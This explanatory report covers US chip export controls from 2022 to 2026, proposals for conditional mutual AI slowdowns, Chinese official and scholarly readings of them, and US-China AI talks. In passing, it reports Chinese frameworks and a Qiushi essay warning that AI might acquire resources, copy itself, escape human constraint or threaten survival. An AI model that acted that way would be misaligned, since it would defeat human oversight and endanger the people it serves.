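# US chip export controls and how China reads American offers of AI restraint

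## What do the chip controls restrict, and what is a conditional AI offer?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and many of the machines that make such chips, and it often refuses to grant one. American officials justify these export controls on military grounds. The controls also protect a large American advantage in compute, the computing power for training and running AI models.

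Over the same years, some Americans worried about what very capable AI systems might do have proposed that the United States slow or cap its own development if China does likewise. The United States is already ahead in compute and controls part of China's chip supply, so a Chinese official could easily take such a proposal as an attempt to freeze the race while America is in front. This interpretation is the lock-in reading. Whether people in Beijing hold it, and whether they are right to, depends a good deal on exactly what Washington restricts and what anyone has offered.

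### Why chips matter

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. To train one, a developer runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through those numbers and adjusts them slightly each time. Nearly all of this work is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, over and over. An ordinary processor performs relatively few of these steps at once, while an AI chip like those the American company Nvidia designs performs many thousands. Running the finished model takes the same arithmetic for every answer. A developer short of chips can therefore train fewer large models and serve fewer users.

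*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute used for notable models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. The largest system in its data as of March 2025 was Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. Its hardware cost about $7 billion, and it needed roughly as much power as 250,000 households.

Chips are also easier to police than the other ingredients of a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by the computer engineer Samar Ansari (2026), gives three reasons from earlier research: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, a few suppliers can shut a buyer out, and arithmetic operations can be counted, which gives a rough measure of what a model might be able to do. Ten thousand servers are also harder to move across a border than an algorithm, which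 can be emailed. So officials who want to hold China back and researchers who want to hold everyone back have both turned to controlling chips.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The present controls begin with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued on October 7. The rule requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. The bureau reviews most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that refusal is the default. Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips, so a rule that covered only shipments from the United States would have restricted little. The bureau therefore also claimed authority over certain foreign-made chips that depend on American software, technology or tools.

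The same rule also restricted chipmaking, because China would not need Nvidia's chips if it could make its own advanced ones. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's official summary, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a Chinese factory counts as advanced if it makes processors with modern three-dimensional transistors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer, or memory chips beyond stated limits. Suppliers need a licence to send equipment to such a factory, and American citizens and companies need one to help it develop or produce the chips.

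How powerful does a chip have to be? The bureau takes the number of operations that the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit is 4,800. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale: in the bureau's own example, 300 trillion operations at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both score exactly 4,800. Nvidia rates its A100, a chip from 2020, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives

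312 × 16 = 4,992

and puts the A100 over the limit by 4 percent. Its successor, the H100, scores nearly 16,000.

In 2022, though, the controls covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This made sense because training a large model means connecting thousands of chips. But a chipmaker could avoid the controls simply by slowing the connection. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the arithmetic speed of the A100 but a slower connection of 400 gigabytes per second.

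A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that route. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a revision under the same main title, dropped the transfer-rate test, so that a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip that scores as little as 1,600 now falls under the strictest controls if its density reaches 5.92. For example, a chip that scored 2,000 on 300 square millimetres would have a density of about 6.7 and need a licence, although its score is less than half the main limit. Without such a test, buyers could wire together more small, efficient chips instead. The bureau also created a lighter procedure, which starts with a notification, for a band of weaker data-centre chips. Nvidia designed the H20, its cut-down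 chip for China, around the new limits.

The 2023 revision also extended the chip licence requirements to a wider group of countries beyond China, including those under an American arms embargo, but exempted close partners. Applications from most of the newly covered countries carry a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or another embargoed country. A Chinese firm could therefore no longer count on a subsidiary in the Gulf, for example, to buy chips it could not buy at home. A companion rule issued the same day added more types of chipmaking equipment to the controls.

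AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, to keep the processor from waiting for data. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced licence requirements for certain kinds of this memory, including foreign-made memory that depends on American technology. According to the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the full package covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, the American register of foreign parties that face special licensing requirements.

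The memory controls may matter as much as the better-known limits on processors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, estimates in its running collection *Geopolitics of AI* that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It thinks that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

By then Washington was most worried about Chinese access to advanced chips through third countries. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Jimmy Goodrich said that Chinese companies such as ByteDance were using large clusters outside China over the internet, and that middlemen were physically diverting chips. The Biden administration responded in its last week with the "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced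 chips almost anywhere, with generous terms for 18 close partners and caps on how much compute most other countries could buy. It would also have controlled the export of model weights, which are a model's trained parameters. *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, by the law firm Steptoe, calls the controls on weights the first of their kind.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that the bureau would not enforce it in the meantime. Officials said it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* that the bureau promised a replacement but did not say when it would come or what it would contain.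 The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 stayed in place, though the administration later licensed sales of the H20 and then of the much stronger H200.

In 2022, American officials justified the chip controls by citing Chinese military and police uses: nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and mass surveillance. The 2023 text repeats the military case, but in it the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. In December 2024, BIS said one of its two main objectives was to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change the future of warfare. That objective is still military, but general-purpose models have military uses, so a policy of slowing military AI is very hard to distinguish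 from a policy of slowing AI in China altogether.

*Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, goes further than the official texts. It describes the Biden policy as "freeze-in-place", a fixed limit on what China could buy that would leave it further behind with each new generation of American chips. The aim, in this account, was as wide a lead as possible. The paper contrasts this with a "sliding scale" under Trump, in which the chips on sale to China improve as Huawei's own chips do. The sliding scale is looser, but it also sets China's allowance according to what keeps American suppliers ahead.

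### How large the compute lead is

The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI, is dated October 27, 2026. It uses customs records and domestic production figures, and it puts 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Using a different method, Pilz and his co-authors found 75 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China in early 2025. Their figures come from a list of individual supercomputers that covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so the difference between 15 and 10 percent doesn't show that China's share fell.

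China's share of the world's AI compute is lower when counted by owner than by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates chip sales from company accounts and industry research, then divides them among buyers. By this method, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Each of the top American cloud companies owned more, with Google at about 25 percent.

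The 5 percent leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips was smuggled into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Google's 25 percent corresponds to about 5 million H100-equivalents, so the world total must be near 20 million and the Chinese 5 percent near 1 million. Adding the middle estimate for smuggling raises the Chinese share to about 8 percent. The 5 percent also leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, which American rules generally permit and for which there is no comparable public total. Depending on what is counted, the Chinese share could be anywhere from 5 percent to somewhat above 10 percent, which is still far from parity.

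This lead in computing power does not translate directly into a lead in model quality. The capability gap, which is the distance between the best American and the best Chinese models, has to be measured separately and has followed quite a different pattern.

### What counts as a conditional offer

A conditional offer is a proposal by one side to limit its AI development if the other accepts a stated limit or condition. Many well-known appeals for restraint are not conditional offers. For example, in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, but the letter did not promise Beijing anything in return for accepting a condition.

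Proposals that do qualify come in three forms, and they treat the American lead in different ways.

In a **mutual slowdown**, both countries keep improving their models but agree to do it more slowly, for instance by limiting how fast the compute used in their largest training runs may grow. They start from their positions on the day they sign, when one country is already ahead.

Under a **common ceiling**, both countries may develop AI up to a stated level. Ansari describes one such scheme, the "Global Compute Pause Button" of Ramiah and colleagues, which would cap the number of operations, require licences for chips and register who holds them. If the ceiling is above the level both countries have reached, the one behind can keep advancing until it catches up. If it is at the current American level, the United States must stop at once and China may in principle catch up, though that depends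 largely on whether it can get the chips.

In the remaining form, **lead first**, the United States and its allies secure a decisive advantage and then negotiate from it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, sketched a strategy of this sort in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would scale up quickly, block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and offer a share in the benefits of AI to countries that stopped competing with it. A Chinese reader can arrive at the lock-in reading without suspecting a hidden motive, because the plan openly includes the lead. Applying that reading to a mutual slowdown or a common ceiling requires an argument, which could fail.

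All three need some way to check that the other side complies. Ansari surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits on compute and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. An on-chip meter that counts operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough. Electricity monitoring can already roughly detect large computing sites, but by itself it cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Anyone who made an offer in 2026 would have to rely on cruder tools, such as power readings and cloud companies' records.

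### Who makes such offers, and who can speak for the United States

Most of the detailed proposals come from researchers. Besides the pause button, Ansari lists a conditional AI safety treaty with mutual verification, from Scholefield and colleagues, and Belfield's plan for an international AI agency and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Belfield also regards the existing American export controls as the start of a non-proliferation regime for AI chips. That description is reasonable from Washington's side. It also means that some of the mechanisms for a future agreement already exist, and that the United States built them to restrain China, the other prospective party.

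Researchers can draft a treaty but cannot carry it out. Company executives can delay their own next model, but they cannot commit their competitors and have no power over export licences. Members of Congress can introduce a bill, which binds nobody until it becomes law. Only the president and those acting for the president can negotiate with Beijing on behalf of the United States. A formal treaty then needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and an agreement that rests on the president's authority alone lasts only as long as later presidents keep to it. A new administration may drop its predecessor's policies, as happened with the diffusion rule, which one administration issued in January 2025 and the next abandoned in May.

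The US government has never, on the public record, formally proposed to China that both countries slow their AI development, and the American calls of 2026 to slow AI did not change this. The closest the two governments have come to agreeing on a limit is a November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement concerns one use of AI and does not limit the pace of development. Chinese officials who want to know what Washington intends have therefore had no official offer to study, only the export licensing rules and the essays, draft treaties and appeals of people who have no power to grant licences.

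## What does Beijing say the controls are for?

On October 8, 2022, within a day of the first chip controls, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the United States was abusing trade measures to maintain its "technological hegemony", according to Reuters' *China says U.S. abusing trade measures with chip export controls* (2022). Chinese officials have repeated that explanation, with small changes, ever since. They say Washington uses national security as a pretext and that its real aim is to stop China from catching up.

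The lock-in reading applies this account of the chip controls to agreements as well. But the ministries' statements are about export rules and sanctions, not offers of restraint, so they are only indirect evidence of how Beijing would receive such an offer.

### The words Chinese officials use

Kabozi (卡脖子), literally "to grip the neck", is the Chinese expression for a foreign power cutting off a technology that China depends on. It became common in 2018, when Washington temporarily barred American suppliers from selling to the telecoms company ZTE and the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* ran a series on 35 technologies that China had not mastered. A year later the United States blocked sales of advanced chips to Huawei, which left the company short of processors for its best phones (Fortune, 2022). Xi Jinping used the word in a speech to scientists on September 11, 2020, saying that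 many kabozi problems came from China's own weakness in basic research. The expression describes China's vulnerability and implies little about American motives. Chinese leaders were worrying about being cut off at least two years before the AI chip controls.

"Technological hegemony" is an accusation about motive. Mao said on October 8 that the United States abuses export controls to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies" because it needs to maintain its hegemony, according to the translation in AP's *China lashes out at latest US export controls on chips*. The commerce ministry has since made the same accusation about AI models. In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering sanctions on Chinese companies over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat*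 (2026) reported that a ministry spokesperson called the possible sanctions a typical example of "AI hegemony". The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too.

"Containment" is a broader charge, and the word recalls American strategy against the Soviet Union. In March 2023, Xi told a domestic political audience that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. That November, he told President Biden in San Francisco that stifling China's technological progress was "nothing but a move to contain China's high-quality development" and to deprive its people of their right to development, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). The ministry's text also includes Biden's reply that the United States does not seek to contain or suppress China's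 development.

The "right to development" is the idea that a country is entitled to grow richer and more advanced, and that others may not take this away. It frames the dispute over chips as a matter of justice. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) lists it as one of four red lines for the United States, along with Taiwan, China's political system, and democracy and human rights, though the ministry uses much harsher language there about Taiwan than about technology.

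"Small yard, high fence" was originally an American phrase, which Biden's officials used to reassure people that they would restrict only a few technologies, but those very strictly. Xi used it against Biden when they met again in Lima on November 16, 2024. He said that small yards and high fences were not what a major country should pursue, according to the American transcript, *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping* (Biden and Xi, 2024). China complains partly that such restrictions are wrong in principle and partly that they no longer cover only a few technologies.

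China's official position changed little between two briefings four years apart. On October 14, 2022, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security to "wantonly hobble" Chinese companies, Xinhua (2022) reported. On November 17, 2026, her colleague Guo Jiakun responded to a new American rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule requires licences for shipments to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because the US Commerce Department sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China illegally. Guo again said that Washington had overstretched national security and was suppressing China's high-tech industries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that he called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application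 of American law outside American territory. He did not say whether chips are being smuggled into China.

### What American officials have said

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Washington wanted to preserve a lead at a technology conference on September 16, 2022, three weeks before the first controls. Chinese officials therefore did not have to invent the idea. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan 2022), the White House text, records a change of doctrine. The United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors. Sullivan said that this no longer suited the times and that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced processors and memory chips, among other basic technologies.

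He then discussed the sanctions on Russia, which had forced that country to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be a "new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries and, over time, degrading their forces on the battlefield. He didn't name China in either passage, but the reference was clear because he ended by describing a competitor determined to overtake American technological leadership. That November, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN published an opinion piece by Lamb (2022), a British-educated commentator, which discussed Sullivan's remarks and complained of a Cold War mentality in American strategy.

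But the speech also supports the official American rationale. Sullivan said that computing was driving "advanced military modernization", and he presented technological leadership as a matter of national security throughout, so he wanted the lead partly for military reasons. A wish to stay ahead is compatible with a fear of Chinese weapons, but Chinese spokespeople treat evidence of the wish as proof that the fear is a pretext.

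The scope of the rules is better evidence of their purpose than the speeches. If the controls were only about weapons, one would expect them to single out military buyers, but a Chinese hospital or video-game company needs a licence for the same chips as a nuclear weapons laboratory does. American officials reply that the Chinese government can make civilian companies share technology with the army, so a civilian buyer's promise is worth little. This is a serious reason for covering the whole country, but it means the controls hold back commercial AI along with military AI. Chinese companies experience them as a limit on their business, whatever the intention was.

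Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" fits the rules of 2022 to 2024 much better. The performance limit for chips stayed the same while American chips improved, and the restrictions on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory made it harder for China to supply itself. Analysts in Washington recognized this goal immediately. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by CSIS, a think tank not known for sympathy with Beijing, described the 2022 controls as transforming American technology competition with China.

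The rules are narrower than the charge that Washington wants to contain China's development as a whole. The factory restrictions apply only to advanced production, which leaves out most of the older chips used in cars and household appliances. Sullivan did call biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" in which American leadership was also a national security imperative, so Chinese officials had some reason to expect more controls. But he called for the largest possible lead in a narrower group of technologies.

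US policy since 2025 has included licensing sales of the H200. A government determined to have the largest possible lead would not do that, and neither would one that expected every advanced chip to reach the Chinese army. Chinese statements about a single American purpose pursued across administrations do not account for this change. The exact motive matters less for the lock-in reading, though, because Americans want to be ahead whether their reason is defence, profit or dominance, and a Chinese official would expect their negotiators to want it too.

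### Turning the complaint into a principle

In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's first general statement of how the world should govern AI. He presented it in Beijing at a forum for countries taking part in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The forum met on October 17 and 18, and the US Commerce Department issued its revised chip rules on the first day. The timing is probably a coincidence, since governments draft such documents well in advance, but the initiative's text is directly relevant to the chip rules.

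Most of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) would be unremarkable in London or Washington. It calls for testing based on levels of risk, models that people can explain and trace, protection of personal data, and AI that always remains under human control. But it also says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It derives several prohibitions from this right, including that countries should not form exclusive groups to obstruct others from developing AI or disrupt the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The document does not name any country, but no other government was restricting AI chips on anything like the American scale.

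A rule that no country may keep another from developing AI can appeal to any government that fears exclusion, while a complaint that the United States is hurting Chinese companies interests mainly China. The rule also casts the export controls, which Washington presents as a contribution to safety, as a violation of good governance. China took this argument to the United Nations within days, in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* observes that Beijing adopted the safety vocabulary of British and American proposals while using the Global AI Governance Initiative to protect its own access to AI.

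The principle does not rule out every conditional offer. The Initiative asks for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules", and a common ceiling on both countries could formally meet that standard. A mutual slowdown is harder to reconcile with it, because if both countries grew at the same rate from unequal starting points, China would remain behind. A lead-first plan contradicts it outright. If a treaty set the same ceiling for both countries but American export controls stayed in force, Chinese diplomats could object that China still lacked equal opportunities despite the equal rules.

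Chinese officials rarely discuss the fact that a strict ban on coercion through supply chains would also bind Beijing. China restricts exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronic and military products need, and has used those restrictions as leverage against the United States.

### How much each kind of source counts

These are all public statements, made with audiences in mind. What they reveal about private belief depends on who is speaking.

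Xi's published words carry the most authority, because officials below him have to work within them. But his speeches to foreign leaders are also diplomacy, so they may not be fully candid. Chinese accounts of summits also need careful reading, because the ministry chooses what to include. For the Lima meeting, the American transcript confirms the remark about the small yard.

The foreign and commerce ministries speak for the government, so their statements are excellent evidence of its position but weaker evidence of what leaders believe. On June 4, 2026, the commerce ministry said that Washington abuses export controls "under the pretext of national security", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). A spokesperson would say the same even if every leader in Beijing privately accepted that the American fear of Chinese weapons was sincere. Small departures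 from the usual wording are more informative. In November 2026, two days before Xi and President Trump were due to meet, the commerce ministry, which has the power to retaliate over trade, threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule but also urged Washington to return to consultation.

The *Global Times*, a nationalist daily in the Communist Party's main newspaper group, prints ministry statements almost word for word. It also runs its own editorials, which are sharper than official statements and aim to stir opinion, though readers abroad often treat everything in the paper as the voice of the leadership. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) agrees closely with the Chinese text in National Business Daily's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026). An article like this deserves as much weight as a ministry statement,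 and more than the paper's attack on Anthropic's call to slow AI in September 2026.

Party journals fall between ministries and newspapers in authority. *Qiushi*, whose name means "seeking truth", is the theoretical journal of the party's Central Committee. When it prints a speech by Xi, the text has Xi's authority. An essay by a less familiar author shows that senior editors found an idea acceptable, and perhaps that somebody wants to try it out, but not that the party has decided to adopt it.

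Scholars and company staff have the least authority but can speak most freely. A professor can make concessions that no spokesperson would, and some professors advise the government. But professors also publish through Chinese editors and know the limits on what they can say, so their departures from the official line are more informative than their agreement with it. Company staff know the effects of a chip shortage first-hand, but they have products to sell and don't take part in negotiations.

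### What scholars and companies add

Cai Cuihong, an American studies professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives an unusually full account of US policy in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (Guancha.cn, 2026). She distinguishes three stages. Trump's first administration targeted particular companies and transactions, with Huawei as the leading case. Biden's officials identified what limits how capable a country's AI can become and placed controls on each factor: chip design, factories, software tools, high-bandwidth memory and model training. She says these controls were aimed at "the entire process by which China's frontier AI capability is generated". In Trump's second term, she says, the United States has also tried to get the rest of the world to adopt American chips, models and standards.

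This is a more careful version of the ministry's case. Cai says that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies really do worry about Chinese military modernisation, and will restrict a technology on that ground even when it has great commercial value. She also says that American government departments have different aims, and that the second Trump term has more room for deals. But she finds a stable consensus across parties, agencies and companies that China is the chief rival in AI. On her account, Americans argue about how to compete and how much to give up for it. She names Anthropic among the companies that support strict chip controls in order to preserve the American advantage. That support helps explain why the company's later appeals for restraint met suspicion in China.

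She thinks the controls have partly worked. Chinese models have approached the frontier despite them, but advanced chips remain China's most obvious bottleneck, and she warns that foreign pressure doesn't automatically make an industry stronger. If Chinese companies respond with duplicated projects and poor substitutes, the gap could become entrenched. Spokespeople who say containment is bound to fail don't usually mention this possibility.

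Prominent figures at Tsinghua University in Beijing have been more vocal about the dangers of AI itself. The computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin and the policy scholar Xue Lan signed a 2024 article in *Science*, with Western colleagues including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, arguing that governments should be ready to halt the development of AI systems that show worrying capabilities. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who is also at Tsinghua, said in Paris in February 2025 that bad relations between Washington and Beijing were hurting joint work on AI risk just as the science was speeding up. Chinese experts can evidently worry about catastrophe without accepting the American case for controls, and Fu's remark implies that the rivalry is one cause of the danger.

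People in the industry talk more about getting chips than about American motives. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. Few of them seem to be looking for a reason to slow down. The blogger jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". He has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet AI far beyond it. If he is right, they would see less to gain from a slowdown than Americans who fear superintelligence do.

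### Does fear of catastrophe soften the view?

Chinese officials have taken the loss of human control over AI more seriously each year since 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the change. A safety framework published in September 2024 under the guidance of China's internet regulator said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then connected loss of control to human survival. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines requiring developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour.

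In his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). In the next sentence, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Ng and Chan, reporting for the Associated Press, took this as an objection to American technology curbs (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). Xi apparently sees making AI safe and lifting the curbs as parts of the same programme.

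Specialists outside China disagree about how much Xi's words on control mean. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called them his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically, but she was not sure he meant what Western safety researchers mean. "Controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity, or a preference for domestic technology. In that last sense, worry about control is a reason to stop depending on American chips and has nothing to do with slowing AI development. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a subtle but real shift, and suggested that loss of control feels more immediate now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier.

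The strongest warning appeared in *Qiushi* on November 16, 2026, the day Washington issued its new chip rule. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), a name that gives no hint of position or employer, wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. The article added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers read the phrase more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

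The warning about survival is one sentence in a long essay, and it comes after deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. The journal's editors kept it in an extract they published on the journal's website on November 27, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), but left out the essay's later criticism of export controls.

That criticism connects the two subjects in the full essay. Qing Yuan argues that because AI risks cross borders, no country can manage them alone, but that "certain countries", an obvious reference to the United States, have imposed round after round of unilateral export controls and formed exclusive clubs. In Qing Yuan's account, this has reduced trust between the major powers and made it hard to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment, so the controls become worse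 as the danger grows.

Alarm about AI has not softened the official view of the controls, and in this essay it is a new reason to object to them. It can also increase suspicion more directly. On September 13, 2026, while others in China were dismissing American warnings about AI as fearmongering, state security minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger Chinese security in response.

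The essay does not propose a slowdown either. Its author wants red lines, warning systems and AI that stays under human control, with reasonable room for industry to experiment. The author advises starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. This is a very modest response to a threat to human survival. The author may not have meant the warning quite literally, or may think the two governments can manage nothing more ambitious for now.

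Cai would go somewhat further. She thinks the two countries could develop common methods for testing whether models help people make biological weapons or whether agents depart from human goals, and could notify each other of serious accidents. She doesn't make this conditional on ending the chip controls, because she expects both governments to keep advanced chips out of any cooperation in the near term. The leaders also seem able to separate AI safety from the chip controls. On November 20, four days after the new chip rule and a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to do some "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of the meeting gives little detail.

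## Have the controls obstructed government talks on AI risk?

Chinese officials have used talks on AI risk to complain about American technology restrictions. But Beijing is not known to have refused such talks, or turned down an agreement on AI risk, because of the chip controls. It does break off talks over other grievances, as in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan.

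The table lists the six main meetings at which the two governments discussed AI.

| Meeting | Who led | Did China raise chips? | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 14, 2024 | White House and State Department officials; a Chinese Foreign Ministry official | It protested against US restrictions on AI | Exchange of views |
| Lima, November 16, 2024 | Biden and Xi | Xi criticised "small yards, high fences" | Humans, not AI, to control the use of nuclear weapons |
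| Beijing, May 13–15, 2026 | Trump and Xi | American accounts conflict | Agreement to start a dialogue |
| New York, September 20, 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; Vice-Premier He Lifeng | No public sign of it | First round of the new dialogue |
| Washington, September 23–25, 2026 | Trump and Xi | No public sign of it | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | Trump and Xi | Unclear; two ministries had protested two days earlier | "Minimum guardrails", undefined |

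These meetings are not fully comparable. The Geneva meeting was held at working level and covered only AI, while the leaders had a few hours to discuss AI, trade, Iran and much else, so a topic could be dropped for lack of time.

### Geneva: experts against diplomats?

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, gives the best-known account of the Geneva talks in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He says the United States sent leading technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also describe a mismatch and say it pulled the discussion towards politics and trade.

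The official accounts support only part of this. The head of the Chinese delegation was a diplomat, Yang Tao, who runs the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). But the White House summary, Watson (2024), *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, also lists China's science ministry, industry ministry, economic planning agency and internet regulator, which run much of Chinese AI policy. Neither government published the names of the junior members, so outsiders can't count the engineers on each side. The two Americans in charge, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, held policy posts themselves. They brought officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, so Chinese delegates could have raised chips with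 the department responsible.

China took a firm stance against US "restrictions and suppression" in AI, according to the ministry's statement as reported by Global Times. The phrase probably referred to chips, though it doesn't mention them, and Reuters had reported earlier that month that Washington was also considering restricting access to advanced models. Each government's account of the meeting records only its own complaint. The American complaint was about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and McGuire doesn't mention it.

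The complaint almost certainly did not prevent an agreement, because neither country expected one. An American official had said beforehand that policies to protect technology were not up for negotiation, according to the South China Morning Post (2024). *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, describes a meeting of mid-level officials for which expectations were low. It also predicted that export controls would remain a sore point in later rounds.

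The two governments did not hold a second round of talks for more than two years after the first. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) attributes this to the change of administration in January 2025, after which a second round was never put on the agenda. That does not explain why there was no second round in the preceding eight months, under Biden. The controls may have contributed, but neither government has said so.

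### Lima: an agreement and a complaint in one meeting

Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the same meeting, Xi complained about high fences and called China's right to development a red line. Beijing could evidently agree on something about AI while objecting to the controls. Washington added restrictions on high-bandwidth memory a few weeks later, and Beijing did not withdraw from the statement.

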